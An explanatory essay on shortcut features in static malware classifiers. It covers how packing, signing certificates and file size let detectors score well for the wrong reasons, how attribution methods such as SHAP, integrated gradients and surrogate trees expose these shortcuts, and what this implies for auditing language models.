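# Shortcut features in malware classifiers, and what the audits that found them can teach about language models

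## How a detector can be right for the wrong reason, and how attribution shows it

Malware is software that harms the person whose computer runs it, for example by stealing passwords, encrypting files for ransom or giving somebody else control of the machine. Antivirus products traditionally recognise it by signatures, patterns copied from known samples, which miss most new malware. Since at least 2001 researchers have also trained classifiers, programs that learn from many examples which properties of a file are associated with malice. These classifiers do extremely well in tests, but some do so by relying on properties that have little to do with malice, such as the tool that compressed the file or the year it was built, and the usual tests do not reveal this. Auditing a model for shortcuts means trying to find out which properties it actually uses. Malware researchers have done a fair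 number of these audits, on models whose inputs are comparatively easy to read. The same problem is harder in language models, which take in and produce text.

### From a file to a verdict

Most Windows programs are Portable Executable (PE) files. A PE file starts with headers that contain the type of processor the program needs, the number of sections that follow, the size of the code, the address where execution starts, and a compile timestamp. The timestamp should record the build date, but anyone can overwrite it. The sections contain the code and its data. An import table lists the functions the program uses from Windows libraries. A publisher can add a digital signature, which lets Windows check where the program came from. Extra bytes can also follow the last section.

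A packer compresses or encrypts a program and restores it at run time, so the code on disk looks like noise. Malware authors pack to hide their code, and legitimate companies pack to save space or to protect theirs from copying. Packing matters for static detectors because they judge a file without running it.

Much later work on static detectors follows the method in *EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018). Anderson and Roth collected 1.1 million files and labelled them using VirusTotal, a service that scans each file with dozens of antivirus products. They labelled a file malicious if more than 40 products flagged it and benign if none did, and left 300,000 files unlabelled. They acknowledge that this labelling rule makes the dataset relatively easy to classify.

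Their software then turned every file into a row of 2,351 numbers. Some come straight from the headers and the section table. Others count how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs, or measure entropy, which is how random the bytes look, in each stretch of the file; packed code tends to look very random. Others summarise the readable strings: how many there are, how long they are, and how many look like web addresses. The names of imported functions aren't numeric, so a hashing function assigns each name to one of a fixed set of columns. This makes an audit harder, because one column can stand for several unrelated functions.

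The model is a set of 100 decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, that together produce a score between 0 and 1. Anderson and Roth tested it on 200,000 files from the last two months of 2017, none of them used in training. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a random malicious file scores higher than a random benign one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The model's AUC exceeded 0.999. At a threshold that allows one false alarm per thousand benign files, it caught about 93% of the malware.

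*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) updates the method with 3.2 million files from September 2023 to December 2024. A file is now labeled malicious if at least five unrelated antivirus products flag it, and benign only if a new scan at least 30 days later still finds nothing. Each file's row has grown to 2,568 numbers. The new ones include the number of certificates in the signature, whether the publisher signed its own certificate, and the gap between the certificate's date and the compile timestamp. Two suspected shortcuts, signatures and build dates, therefore have their own columns. The benchmark model, trained on 52 weeks of files and tested on the next 12, reaches an AUC of 0.9969.

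### What a test from the same collection can't expose

A score like 0.999 measures performance on new files from the same collection as the training files. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example of how such a score can mislead. The researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network correctly classified new pictures with the same arrangement, but its performance fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes, because it had learned position and ignored shape. Shape, position and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) all solve the original test, so nobody can tell from the score, however high, which one the network used.

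Packing can take the place of position in this example. Suppose 95% of the malicious files in a collection are packed, but only 5% of the benign ones are. A model that uses only packing would get 95% of a balanced test set right, and a larger test set from the same source would only make that estimate more precise. Packing would then be a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in the available data but is expected to fail when conditions change. Testing on later files, as both versions of EMBER do, is stricter than using a random split, but the later files still come through the same channel and are labeled by the same rule.

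Joyce and colleagues tested that labelling rule with a "challenge set" of 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product had flagged at first. When these files replaced the malware in the ordinary test, the AUC fell from 0.9969 to 0.9542, and the area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.997 to 0.57. Part of the second fall occurred because that score depends on the share of malware in the test, which had dropped from half of the files to about one in fifty. Still, the ordinary test had left out a group of files on which the model is much weaker.

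Files from someone else's collection are a harder test for a detector. In *Machine Learning Transferability for Malware Detection*, Vieira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on EMBER files and a smaller collection, BODMAS. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 97.5% of the malware in its own test split and 96.3% in TRITIUM, a set of threats from 2022. It caught 35.5% in the very large SOREL-20M collection and 9.4% in ERMDS, a set of deliberately obfuscated files.

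This result alone doesn't show that the detector had a shortcut. The disguise changed more in the files than whatever the model relied on, so even a detector without a shortcut would probably do somewhat worse. Anderson and Roth faced the same ambiguity with a free Adobe classifier that used seven features. Its benign training files came largely from Windows, and critics suspected that it separated Windows files from everything else. It raised false alarms on 53% of the benign files in the EMBER test set. That fits the suspicion, but Anderson and Roth point out that outdated training data could also explain it.

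### Present, used, harmful

Discussions of shortcuts often conflate three claims that need different evidence: that a correlation exists in the data, that a model uses it, and that using it will cause harm.

Counting can show that a feature correlates with the label, without training a model. In BODMAS, the malicious files date from August 2019 to September 2020, while the benign files go back to January 2007, so anything that tracks a file's age will tend to predict the label. For one of its analyses, *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) removes this mismatch by keeping only benign files from the same period as the malware.

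*Spurious reliance* is a model's use of a shortcut in its decisions, and establishing it requires examining the model. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) did this with Android malware detectors in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*. They found that about 80% of all apps in a popular archive come from the Google Play store, but about 70% of those flagged by at least ten antivirus products come from Chinese app markets. A researcher who samples carelessly therefore gets benign apps mostly from Google Play and malware mostly from Chinese markets. Arp and colleagues deliberately built such a dataset, with 10,000 benign apps from Google Play and 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese markets, and trained linear classifiers on it. The address play.google.com was one of the five features that most strongly marked an app as benign.

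They then replaced the Chinese malware with 1,000 malicious apps from Google Play. The share of malware caught fell from 96.4% to 84.6% with one set of features and from 88.3% to 73.4% with another. Accuracy with the first set fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, because benign apps outnumbered malicious ones ten to one. Malware that got past Google's own checks may also be harder to detect for other reasons, which could explain some of the drop. Still, together with the play.google.com finding, the result is good evidence that the detectors relied on where apps came from.

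Whether this reliance is harmful depends on where people use the detector. If a company signs all its software and allows nothing else on its machines, a missing signature is an excellent warning sign. On the open internet, where many hobbyists publish unsigned programs, the same rule produces false alarms. Arp and colleagues therefore recommend writing down the system's objective in advance and checking the learned correlations against it.

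Someone has to judge whether a feature is spurious, and the grounds vary. In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that isn't causal. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, read 287 machine-learning papers on the subject and found causal reasoning in only 12. In 126 papers the complaint was that the correlation would not generalise to new data, in 104 that it was irrelevant to the task, in 80 that it was harmful, and in 53 that a human would not use it (some papers made several complaints). All of these objections apply to a well-known X-ray model that was supposed to detect pneumonia. It picked up a metal token that technicians place on the patient, which was visible in the corner of the image and showed which hospital the image came from.

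### Shapley values

An *attribution* is a score for each input feature that measures how much the feature contributed to one output of a model. The method most common in malware work comes from game theory, where Shapley values divide a payoff among players who produced it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adapted it to models under the name SHAP. One reveals the features of a file one at a time and records how the expected score moves at each step. Because the movement can depend on the order, one averages over all orders. For feature $i$ out of a set $F$ the result is

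$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $v(S)$ is the expected score when only the features in $S$ are known. The bracket is the change in that score when feature $i$ is also known. The fraction is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

Take a detector with only two features, whether a file is packed and whether it is unsigned, and suppose it gives these scores:

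| | Signed | Unsigned |
|---|---|---|
| Not packed | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Packed | 0.40 | 0.90 |

Suppose also that half of the comparison files are packed, half are unsigned, and the two properties are independent, so each of the four cells holds a quarter of the files. Before either property of a file is known, its expected score is the average of the four cells' scores, 0.40. A file that is both packed and unsigned scores 0.90. Attribution has to divide the difference of 0.50 between the two properties.

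If we reveal the packing first, packed files average (0.40 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.65, so packing adds 0.25 to the base value of 0.40. The missing signature then raises the score to 0.90, adding another 0.25. In the opposite order, unsigned files average (0.20 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.55, so the missing signature adds 0.15 and packing adds the remaining 0.35. Averaged over both orders, "packed" gets 0.30 and "unsigned" gets 0.20. Shapley values always sum to the difference between the actual score and the base value, which here is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50.

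With 2,351 features nobody can go through every order, so practical tools sample orders or exploit the structure of the trees. Engineers at Endgame, a security company that later joined Elastic, applied SHAP to the EMBER model. Elastic's *Opening the machine learning black box with model interpretability* reports that the most important single feature is the machine type, the header field for the kind of processor. A plot of all 2,351 scores would have been unreadable, so for individual files the engineers added up the scores within each of the eight feature groups (headers, imports, strings and so on). These totals help an analyst decide which part of a file to look at. The scores don't show whether the machine type has anything to do with malice or only reflects where the files came from.

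### Integrated gradients and surrogate trees

Attribution for neural networks can also use the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when an input changes slightly and takes little computation. But a gradient taken only at the file in question can mislead. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the input is the whole reason the output is 1.

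Their remedy, *integrated gradients*, is to start from a blank input $x'$, the baseline, walk in a straight line to the real input $x$, and add up the gradients on the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the walk goes from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1. With several features, the attributions again add up, this time to the difference between the output at $x$ and the output at the baseline. For a picture, the baseline might be a black image. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest setting the numbers that represent each word to zero, which doesn't correspond to any actual sentence.

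Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree even on simple functions. Suppose a function outputs the smaller of its two inputs, and the inputs go from a baseline of (0, 0) to (1, 3). Integrated gradients give the first input all the credit because it is the smaller one along the straight line between those points. Shapley values give each input half, because raising either one alone leaves the output at 0, so the input raised second gets the credit, and the method averages over both orders. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer to the other is somewhat subjective.

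A *surrogate tree* explains a model with rules instead of scores. To build one, an analyst runs the complex model on a large set of files and trains a small decision tree to predict its verdicts. The tree must learn from those verdicts rather than the true labels because it is meant to imitate the model, mistakes included. In the worked example in *ReasonX* (2026), the tree that imitates a neural network has at most three levels of questions, so a person can read it in a minute. The idea goes back at least to TREPAN, a 1995 method that *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) lists among the early ones. In *AI/ML for Network Security*, Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022) built a tool, Trustee, on this principle and used it to find evidence of shortcuts in published network security models.

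How far one can trust the tree depends on its fidelity. In *UNAD+* (2026), a detector of network attacks, fidelity means how accurately the surrogate reproduces the original classifier's behaviour. Even a tree that agrees with the model on 98% of files can omit a rule that applies to the other 2%. *Hacking a surrogate model approach to XAI* (2024) proves, for a simple setting, that the operator of a discriminatory model can keep the discrimination out of a surrogate tree of limited size. One could require exact agreement on all possible inputs. For any collection of trees, an exactly equivalent single tree does exist, but even checking that the two are equivalent is computationally intractable in general.

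### Why an attribution is evidence and not proof

Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, that none of them is free of assumptions. The two-feature detector's attributions, for example, depend on the choice of comparison files. If the detector and the file stay the same but 90% of the comparison files are packed, the base value rises to 0.60, the credit for packing drops from 0.30 to 0.06, and the missing signature gets 0.24. Both attributions are correct relative to their comparison groups, but an auditor who reports only the second might well conclude that packing hardly matters.

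In practice the assumptions make a large difference. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The example also depended on "packed" and "unsigned" being independent, because the two usual ways of filling in an unrevealed feature agree only when features are independent. Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026) stress in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* that the features of real PE files are not independent, and the resulting failures are serious enough to need separate treatment.

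An attribution also doesn't measure how much the score would change if the feature changed. In the example, packing received an attribution of 0.30, but unpacking the file and leaving it unsigned would lower the score from 0.90 to 0.20, a drop of more than twice that amount.

An *intervention* is a deliberate change to an input, a dataset or a model's internal state, made to see whether the output changes. Geirhos and colleagues retell a case from animal psychology in which rats seemed to find their way through a maze by the colours of its walls, even though rats see colour poorly. The rats were smelling the paint, and their apparent ability to tell colours apart disappeared once the experimenters controlled for the smell. The experimenters could find this out by removing one cue and leaving the other in place, without a theory of the rat's brain.

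Changing one feature at a time can be hard with files, because unpacking a program also changes its size, its entropy and its visible imports. Editing a single number in the feature row avoids this, but the edited row may describe a file that could not exist, and a model's output on impossible inputs is weak evidence about its behaviour on real ones. An intervention still tests something that attribution alone cannot, and agreement between the two is much stronger evidence than either one alone.

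The audit itself also needs checking. Sundararajan and colleagues found no empirical test that could distinguish a misbehaving model from a misbehaving attribution method. If the play.google.com feature gets a high score, the model may rely on it, or the method may be wrong. Telling which requires *ground truth*, independent knowledge of what the model relies on. (Security papers often use the term to mean correct labels.) Ground truth in the first sense is usually unavailable for a model trained on found data. Experimenters can create some by planting a shortcut in the training data, so that they know what a good audit should find.

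### Five questions for every audit

These distinctions lead to five questions, which apply to malware detectors and language models alike:

1. What did the auditors score: single columns, groups of columns, bytes, words, or something inside the model?
2. Who judged the feature to be spurious, and on what grounds?
3. What ground truth was there?
4. Did an intervention confirm the finding?
5. What happened after the repair?

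Removing a shortcut often leaves a *proxy* behind, another feature that carries much the same information. Geirhos and colleagues mention a hiring tool at Amazon that favoured men. Removing applicants' names did not remove the bias, because the names of women's colleges still revealed their gender.

The Android experiment does fairly well on this list. Arp and colleagues scored individual features of a linear model. They made the judgement themselves, reasoning that the store an app comes from is irrelevant to whether it is malicious. They had no independent knowledge of what the model relied on, though they knew exactly how they had skewed the data. They intervened on the dataset by changing the source of the malware, and the result confirmed the suspicion, with the reservation already made. The repaired classifier, trained on Google Play apps alone, had a lower and more believable score,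 but that doesn't show it was free of other shortcuts.

### What changes with a language model

Software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the program picks one, appends it and repeats. The text has no equivalent of a column called "has a signature" that means the same thing in every row, and a token's contribution depends on its neighbours. Geirhos and colleagues describe how BERT, an early language model, beat chance at picking the right line of argument merely by detecting the word "not". An attribution method can assign that word a high score, but "not" matters to the meaning of many sentences, so the score alone doesn't identify a shortcut. Intervening is also harder, because deleting "not" from an argument changes its meaning and perhaps the correct answer, whereas a program will normally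 run as before after an auditor overwrites its compile timestamp.

Attribution is also harder to apply to a language model's output. All the formulas above divide up a single number, such as a malware detector's score, but a language model may write a page of advice. The auditor has to choose a number to attribute, such as the probability of "yes" relative to "no" at a particular place in the answer, and the result applies only to that number.

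Anyone with the EMBER training files can count how many benign ones carry a signature, so it is easy to check whether a correlation exists before looking at a model. Large language models train on trillions of tokens, much of it text from the web. The leading developers don't publish this data, and there is too much of it for their own staff to read. So an auditor of a language model often has to start from the model's behaviour and guess which correlation produced it.

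## Packers: a detector that learns the wrapping instead of the program

Packing is a convenient shortcut to study because researchers can add it themselves. If they pack a harmless program, the new file does the same thing when it runs but looks quite different on disk. If a detector accepts the original and rejects the packed version, packing must be the reason. Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues (2020) used this approach in the twelve experiments of *When Malware is Packin’ Heat*.

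Aghakhani and colleagues were testing an explanation that many experts had long suspected for why static detectors did well even on packed files, whose code they can't read. The suspicion was that the models had learned to recognise packing, which is more common in malware. But in three years of data from a security vendor's customers, up to half of the benign files were packed too, against about 75% of the malicious ones. A detector that treats packed files as malicious would raise many false alarms on such a population. Yet of the 30 papers on static detection that Aghakhani and colleagues reviewed, ten didn't mention packing or similar ways of disguising code, and another ten covered only unpacked programs.

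### Building a collection with known packing

The researchers needed to know whether each file was malicious and whether it was packed. They started with 85,984 programs from the vendor and EMBER, and dropped 4,113 whose labels differed between sources. To detect packing, they ran each program and checked whether it wrote new code into memory and then jumped to that code. They also searched the files for traces of known packers.

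This still missed a good deal of packing. 5,752 malicious files showed no sign of it, but when the researchers inspected 20 of them by hand, 18 contained an unpacking routine. They therefore discarded all the malware that seemed unpacked, so every malicious file in their experiments is packed. By contrast, they found no packing when they inspected 100 supposedly unpacked benign files by hand.

The remaining "wild" set has 4,396 unpacked benign files, 12,647 packed benign files and 33,681 packed malicious files. The team ran all 50,724 through nine free and commercial packers and a tenth they had written themselves. Most of the experiments leave out the tenth. None of the nine could pack every program. The ten packers produced 341,444 new files, 290,721 of them from the nine. These files form the "lab" set, for which the exact packer is known, and bring the total across both sets to 392,168.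 About 95% of the repacked programs behaved like the originals.

Each file became a row of 56,543 numbers. Unlike EMBER's hashed columns, each column here usually stands for one thing, such as an imported function, a readable string, or a particular six-byte sequence anywhere in the file. The main model was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. A support vector machine and a neural network showed similar trends.

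### The verdict follows the packer

For the first experiment, Aghakhani and colleagues trained the model on 3,956 unpacked benign files and the same number of packed malicious ones. On new files of the same two kinds, it wrongly flagged 2.64% of the benign files and missed 3.82% of the malware. On packed benign files, the false alarm rate rose to 23.40%.

That is a ninefold increase, but the model still classified more than three quarters of the packed benign files correctly, so it hadn't simply learned to treat every packed file as malicious. Differences between packers probably explain much of this. In the wild set, the tools found 13 packers only in malware, and one, MPRESS, in 955 malicious files and 3 benign ones. A model trained on such files can learn the marks of the packers that malware authors prefer. When the researchers repeated the test on lab files, using the same nine packers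 for malicious and benign programs, a model that had seen no packed benign files in training flagged 99.76% of the packed benign files as malicious.

The packers were very easy to tell apart. The team trained a model to identify a program's packer, regardless of whether the program was malicious, and it was right more than 99.9% of the time for each of the nine packers.

The "good" and "bad" packer experiment tested whether the model relied on the packer or the program. In the training data, every benign file was packed with one of four "good" packers and every malicious file with one of five "bad" ones. The researchers then tested the model on files with the two groups of packers swapped. They repeated this for every way of dividing the nine packers into four and five. Accuracy ranged from 0.01% to 12.57%.

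The researchers fixed the pairing of packer and label in training and reversed it in the test, and the model's verdicts followed the packer. The model was wrong almost every time, while one that had learned nothing would have got about half the files right, so it must have been tracking the packer closely and ignoring nearly everything else. This is stronger evidence of spurious reliance than a high attribution score would be, and it required no attribution method. However, the experiment shows what a model will do when the data allow it, and real collections are seldom this lopsided.

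### What survives packing

Somewhat to their surprise, Aghakhani and colleagues found that packing does not destroy all information about a program. If it did, a model trained on equally packed benign and malicious files could only guess. As they raised the share of packed files among the benign lab files in training from 0% to 100%, the false alarm rate on packed files fell from 99.76% to 16.03%. With only packed files in training, the model raised false alarms on 12.24% of all benign test files and missed 11.16% of the malware.

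In the same experiment with files collected in the wild, the false alarm rate on unpacked benign files rose from 3.18% to 16.24% as they made up less of the training set.

In another experiment, they packed every file with the same packer, testing one packer at a time, so that the classifier could not use the choice of packer as a clue. Depending on the packer, the false alarm rate ranged from 3.5% to 10% and the rate of missed malware from 2.7% to 9%. Packers evidently preserve some information about the original program. UPX keeps one imported function from each library the program uses, and the import features alone gave 89% accuracy on UPX-packed files. Themida keeps the Rich header, a block in which Microsoft's build tools record the compiler and other components used. That block alone gave 89% accuracy on Themida-packed files.

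This information may have little to do with whether a program is malicious. The size of the program's initialised data was the most important header field for eight of the nine packers. Malicious files had larger values than benign ones with five of those packers and smaller values with the other three, although the researchers had drawn all the files from the same pool of programs. A rule learned from the first five packers, that larger values indicate malware, would be wrong for the other three. *BenchMFC* (2024), which retrained models on packed samples, similarly reports that packers preserve signals that appear to work, but it leaves open how robust those signals are.

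### Packers the model has never seen

Malware authors often write their own packers, so a useful detector has to work on unfamiliar ones. Aghakhani and colleagues tested this by training the model on eight packers and testing it on a ninth, repeating the process for each of the nine. The false alarm rate was between 5% and 17% for six packers, but 43.65% for tElock, 47.49% for PECompact and 83.06% for kkrunchy. The model missed less than 5% of malware in every case, so its errors on new packers were mainly harmless programs classified as malicious.

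The most important features, which explain this result, were byte sequences from the headers of cabinet files, compressed archives that many Windows installers carry. Most packers leave these headers readable. In the wild set, 6,717 benign files and 1,269 malicious ones had them. Packing every program several times widened the gap to 28,765 benign files and 2,428 malicious ones, so the lab set strengthened this correlation even though the researchers had built it to cancel out another. They had managed to pack only 181 benign programs with such headers using tElock, and the model flagged files as malicious when its usual sign of a benign file was missing. kkrunchy strips out a file's version information, which the model also relied on.

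A model trained on wild files and tested on lab files did even worse, with false alarms on 43% to 100% of the benign files, depending on the packer. When the researchers gave it only the Rich header columns, false alarms on files packed with Petite dropped from 75% to 8%. The full rows had included those columns, but training had favoured others that separated the wild files more sharply. A model trained on lab files and tested on packed wild files missed about 42% of the malware.

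### A packer that hides almost everything

Since real packers leave traces, the team designed its own packer to leave none. The packer encrypts the whole program with AES, a standard cipher, and attaches the result to the same small loader every time. When the file runs, the loader decrypts the program and starts it. Apart from the encrypted block, two files packed this way look identical to a static detector.

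The model still got 72.67% of the test files right. Encryption hides a program's contents but not its length, and the benign programs in this collection happened to be larger. A longer encrypted block also raises the whole file's entropy. After the researchers removed the columns for file size and entropy, accuracy fell to 56.85%.

That was still above chance, and the researchers traced the excess to how they had prepared the data. They had used a collection with more malware than benign software to choose which strings and byte sequences to record, so the chosen ones were slightly more likely to appear in malicious files. When they repeated the selection on a balanced set of AES-packed files, accuracy fell to 50%.

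Few audits have a baseline like this one. Because the contents of the files were unreadable, the researchers knew what a classifier should score without a shortcut, and any higher score had to come from a shortcut or a flaw in the experiment. Size was also available to the classifiers in all the other experiments, where nothing would have drawn attention to it. The researchers had already removed a similar imbalance, a surplus of program libraries among the benign files (4,005 against 598), because they happened to notice it.

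### Antivirus products make the same mistake and pass it on

To see how commercial products treat packing, Aghakhani and colleagues took 613 harmless programs from a fresh installation of Windows 10, packed them with Themida, which software companies use legitimately, and submitted them to VirusTotal. Of these programs, 564 (92%) were flagged by more than ten products. Six of the engines on VirusTotal are described by their vendors as machine-learning detectors that use only static features, and 553 of the programs were flagged by at least five of these six.

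In a larger test, they submitted 6,000 benign and 6,000 malicious files for each packer. The six engines flagged between 67% and 92% of the benign files, and across all engines and packers the rates for benign and malicious files differed by less than two percentage points. One engine, for example, flagged 81.5% of the benign files packed with PELock and 81.7% of the malicious ones. An engine's verdict on a packed program was therefore almost no help in telling whether the program was malicious.

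Aghakhani and colleagues conclude that the engines have learned to detect packing. That is plausible, but nobody outside the companies knows how the engines classify files, and a vendor could also have a policy of distrusting packed files it has never seen.

Either way, the errors spread, because researchers commonly take their labels from VirusTotal. If antivirus products flag packed benign programs, those programs enter research datasets as malware, and models trained on them learn that packing is malicious. Such a model may later become a product whose verdicts help label the next dataset. Under EMBER2024's threshold of five unrelated products, most of the 613 Windows programs could have counted as malware. No test on data labelled this way would reveal the problem, because the test labels contain the same mistake.

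To keep their labels accurate, Aghakhani and colleagues used only files for which the antivirus verdict agreed with what the vendor's sandbox observed when the file ran. This rule discards packed benign programs that antivirus products wrongly flag, so the packed benign files that remain may be somewhat easier to classify than those found in practice.

### How Trustee grows its tree

Controlling the data shows that packing matters, but not which columns a model uses to recognise it. Aghakhani and colleagues counted the important columns by type and found that between 44 and 49 of the top 50 in the wild set were runs of six bytes. The bytes alone don't show what they belong to, so someone has to find them in actual files. In *Beyond the Wrapper*, Mohammed and Zhang (2026) did this for the same wild files, using Trustee, the surrogate-tree tool by Jacobs and colleagues, to pick out the columns.

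Trustee needs the model and a set of files, usually the training set. It then works as follows:

1. It gets the model's verdict on every file, to use as the label.
2. It draws a random sample of the files, splits it into a training part and a test part, and grows an ordinary decision tree on the training part.
3. It finds the test files on which the tree and the model disagree and adds them to the pool once more, with the model's verdicts. Later samples will contain them more often, so later trees get more practice on the cases that earlier trees got wrong.
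4. After *N* rounds of steps 2 and 3, it keeps the tree with the highest fidelity.
5. It prunes that tree to the *k* branches that handle the most files.
6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 *S* times, compares the resulting trees pair by pair, and returns the one that agrees most often with the others.

Pruning makes the tree readable. The full tree for one detector of network attacks had 899 nodes, and Jacobs and colleagues could learn something from it only after they cut it to three main branches. The final comparison guards against an unlucky sample. In 50 runs without this comparison, some trees agreed with the rest on only about 80% of cases.

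Jacobs and colleagues suggest starting with *S* = 10, *N* = 50, samples of 30% of the data and *k* = 10. Mohammed and Zhang used *S* = 10, *N* = 20 and samples of 10%.

### From a compiler string to certificates

Mohammed and Zhang built six mixes of about 8,792 files. Half of each mix was packed malware and the other half was benign files. Across the six mixes, the share of benign files that were packed rose from none to all. For each mix they trained TabNet, a neural network for tabular data, five times on different samples, ran Trustee on each trained model, and looked up the highest-ranked columns in the files.

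| Benign files that are packed | Unpacked benign | Packed benign | Packed malware | Top-ranked features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4,396 | 0 | 4,396 | The string QQSV, in four of five runs |
| 20% | 3,517 | 879 | 4,396 | Bytes from signing certificates |
| 40% | 2,637 | 1,758 | 4,396 | Bytes from signing certificates |
| 60% | 1,758 | 2,637 | 4,396 | Bytes from signing certificates |
| 80% | 879 | 3,517 | 4,396 | Bytes from signing certificates; in one run, "://www" |
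| 100% | 0 | 4,396 | 4,396 | Bytes from signing certificates, text fragments |

The string QQSV is four machine instructions read as text. The instructions save values before a function starts its work. The files that contain them also carry the Rich header of Microsoft's build tools, and Mohammed and Zhang conclude that the sequence is a trace of the compiler. It occurred in 3,018 of the 4,396 unpacked benign files and in fewer than 400 of the malicious ones, because packing compresses or encrypts the code, which removes the sequence. In this mix of files, QQSV mostly indicates that a file is unpacked.

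Once the benign files also included packed ones, QQSV became less useful, and byte sequences from signing certificates replaced it. In the 40% mix, one such sequence appeared in about two thirds of the packed benign files, 61% of the unpacked benign files and 4% of the malware. Certificates survive packing because a publisher can sign a program after packing it, and the signature is stored in extra bytes at the end of the file. The certificate sequences still dominated when every file in the mix was packed and packing could no longer distinguish the two classes.

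Balancing the data removed the packing shortcut, but the model then relied on signatures, which have no more to do with what the program does. Training rewarded any feature that separated the two classes, whether or not it reflected behaviour, and signatures were the next most useful once packing no longer separated them. Accuracy stayed above 90% throughout, so it did not reveal the change.

Jacobs and colleagues found the same problem in a detector of network attacks that had 4,480 columns, each holding one bit of a packet header. Its tree relied on a counter that differed between attacks and normal traffic only because the attacks had come from outside the network. The researchers blanked out those bits and other prominent ones, retrained the model, and repeated this until only the bits of a single optional field were left. The model still separated the attacks in that dataset almost perfectly,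 with a score of 0.990 out of 1. When data has thousands of columns and comes from one source, an auditor who removes shortcuts one by one may give up while the model can still use others.

Mohammed and Zhang also repeated their analysis with XGBoost, a boosted-tree model like EMBER's, and found the same move to certificates. This suggests that the cause lies in the data and not in one type of model. For the first mix, however, the top five features and their importance scores reported for XGBoost match those for TabNet to three decimals, including in the one run where QQSV didn't come first. A copying error seems likelier than two different models producing identical results, so the comparison is informative only from the second mix on.

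### How much of this holds up

*Beyond the Wrapper*'s headline claim is that more than 85 to 90% of the features Trustee marked as important had nothing to do with malicious behaviour. Mohammed and Zhang don't show the count behind it, but they print the top three features of each run for three of the mixes. They treat sequences of machine instructions as behavioural. By that rule, 7 of the 15 entries for the 80% mix are behavioural, as are 13 of the 45 entries (29%) across all three mixes. Weighting the entries by importance lowers that 29% to about 19%. The longer lists behind these tables may contain a smaller proportion of instruction sequences, but the published entries don't support a behavioural share of 10 to 15%.

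These 15 runs do support a weaker claim. In 14 of them, the most important feature was not an instruction sequence, and it usually had about half of the tree's total importance.

The figure also depends on how Mohammed and Zhang sorted the features. They did this by hand with help from security experts, and they report no check on whether other experts would have agreed. Experts could reasonably disagree about QQSV, for example. It consists of four machine instructions, but it counts as an artefact because it entered the table as a string. A column for the instructions "jump, move, push, push" counts as behaviour, though it may well reflect how some compiler generates code just as much as QQSV does.

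Another high-ranking column in the first mix, "similarity", belongs to none of the nine feature types that Aghakhani and colleagues describe. According to the dataset's description, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, the table also has columns for each file's source, packer and label. Mohammed and Zhang removed some columns that would have revealed the answer. If "similarity" is a remaining column of this kind, the model was partly using information that isn't in the file.

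The mixes also limit the conclusions because none contains unpacked malware, which Aghakhani and colleagues had discarded. In the first five mixes, the rule "unpacked means benign" therefore always holds, however many packed benign files are added. To separate packing from malice completely, the mixes would need both packed and unpacked files of each class. The repeated runs are also less independent than they look. The first mix needs 4,396 unpacked benign files and the collection has exactly that many, so all five runs used the same benign half.

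Mohammed and Zhang report the accuracy of their models but not the fidelity of their trees, and this matters most in their last experiment, on EMBER. In the first run, one entropy column accounted for all of the tree's feature importance. In the second, the import of a Windows drawing function did, and in the third it was mainly the number of web addresses. They take this to mean that the model depends on a single feature at a time. But if the model depended on one column, the same column should appear in each run, and it's hard to believe that a detector with over 95% accuracy classified programs by whether they import one drawing function. More likely, the trees imitated the model poorly or picked at random among many columns that carry similar information.

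A tree can match a model's every verdict and still be wrong about which bytes the model needs, as Jacobs and colleagues found when they checked one of their own. The model distinguished virtual private network (VPN) traffic from other traffic using 784 bytes of each recording. Trustee's tree used three of those bytes and matched the model's verdict on every test case. The researchers then overwrote these three bytes in the VPN recordings with values typical of the other class. If the tree had been right, the model would have misclassified all of them, but its accuracy didn't change. The tree had correctly identified a shortcut in the header, but neighbouring bytes carried the same information, and performance dropped to roughly chance only after the researchers had overwritten the first 128 bytes.

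For this reason, the last step in Jacobs and colleagues' procedure is to change the data or the model and see whether the explanation holds. Mohammed and Zhang skipped that step. They could have removed the signatures from signed benign programs, which would still run, and checked whether the model began to flag the programs as malware. Without such a test, their trees are good evidence that certificate bytes separate the classes in this collection, but weaker evidence that the models rely on those bytes.

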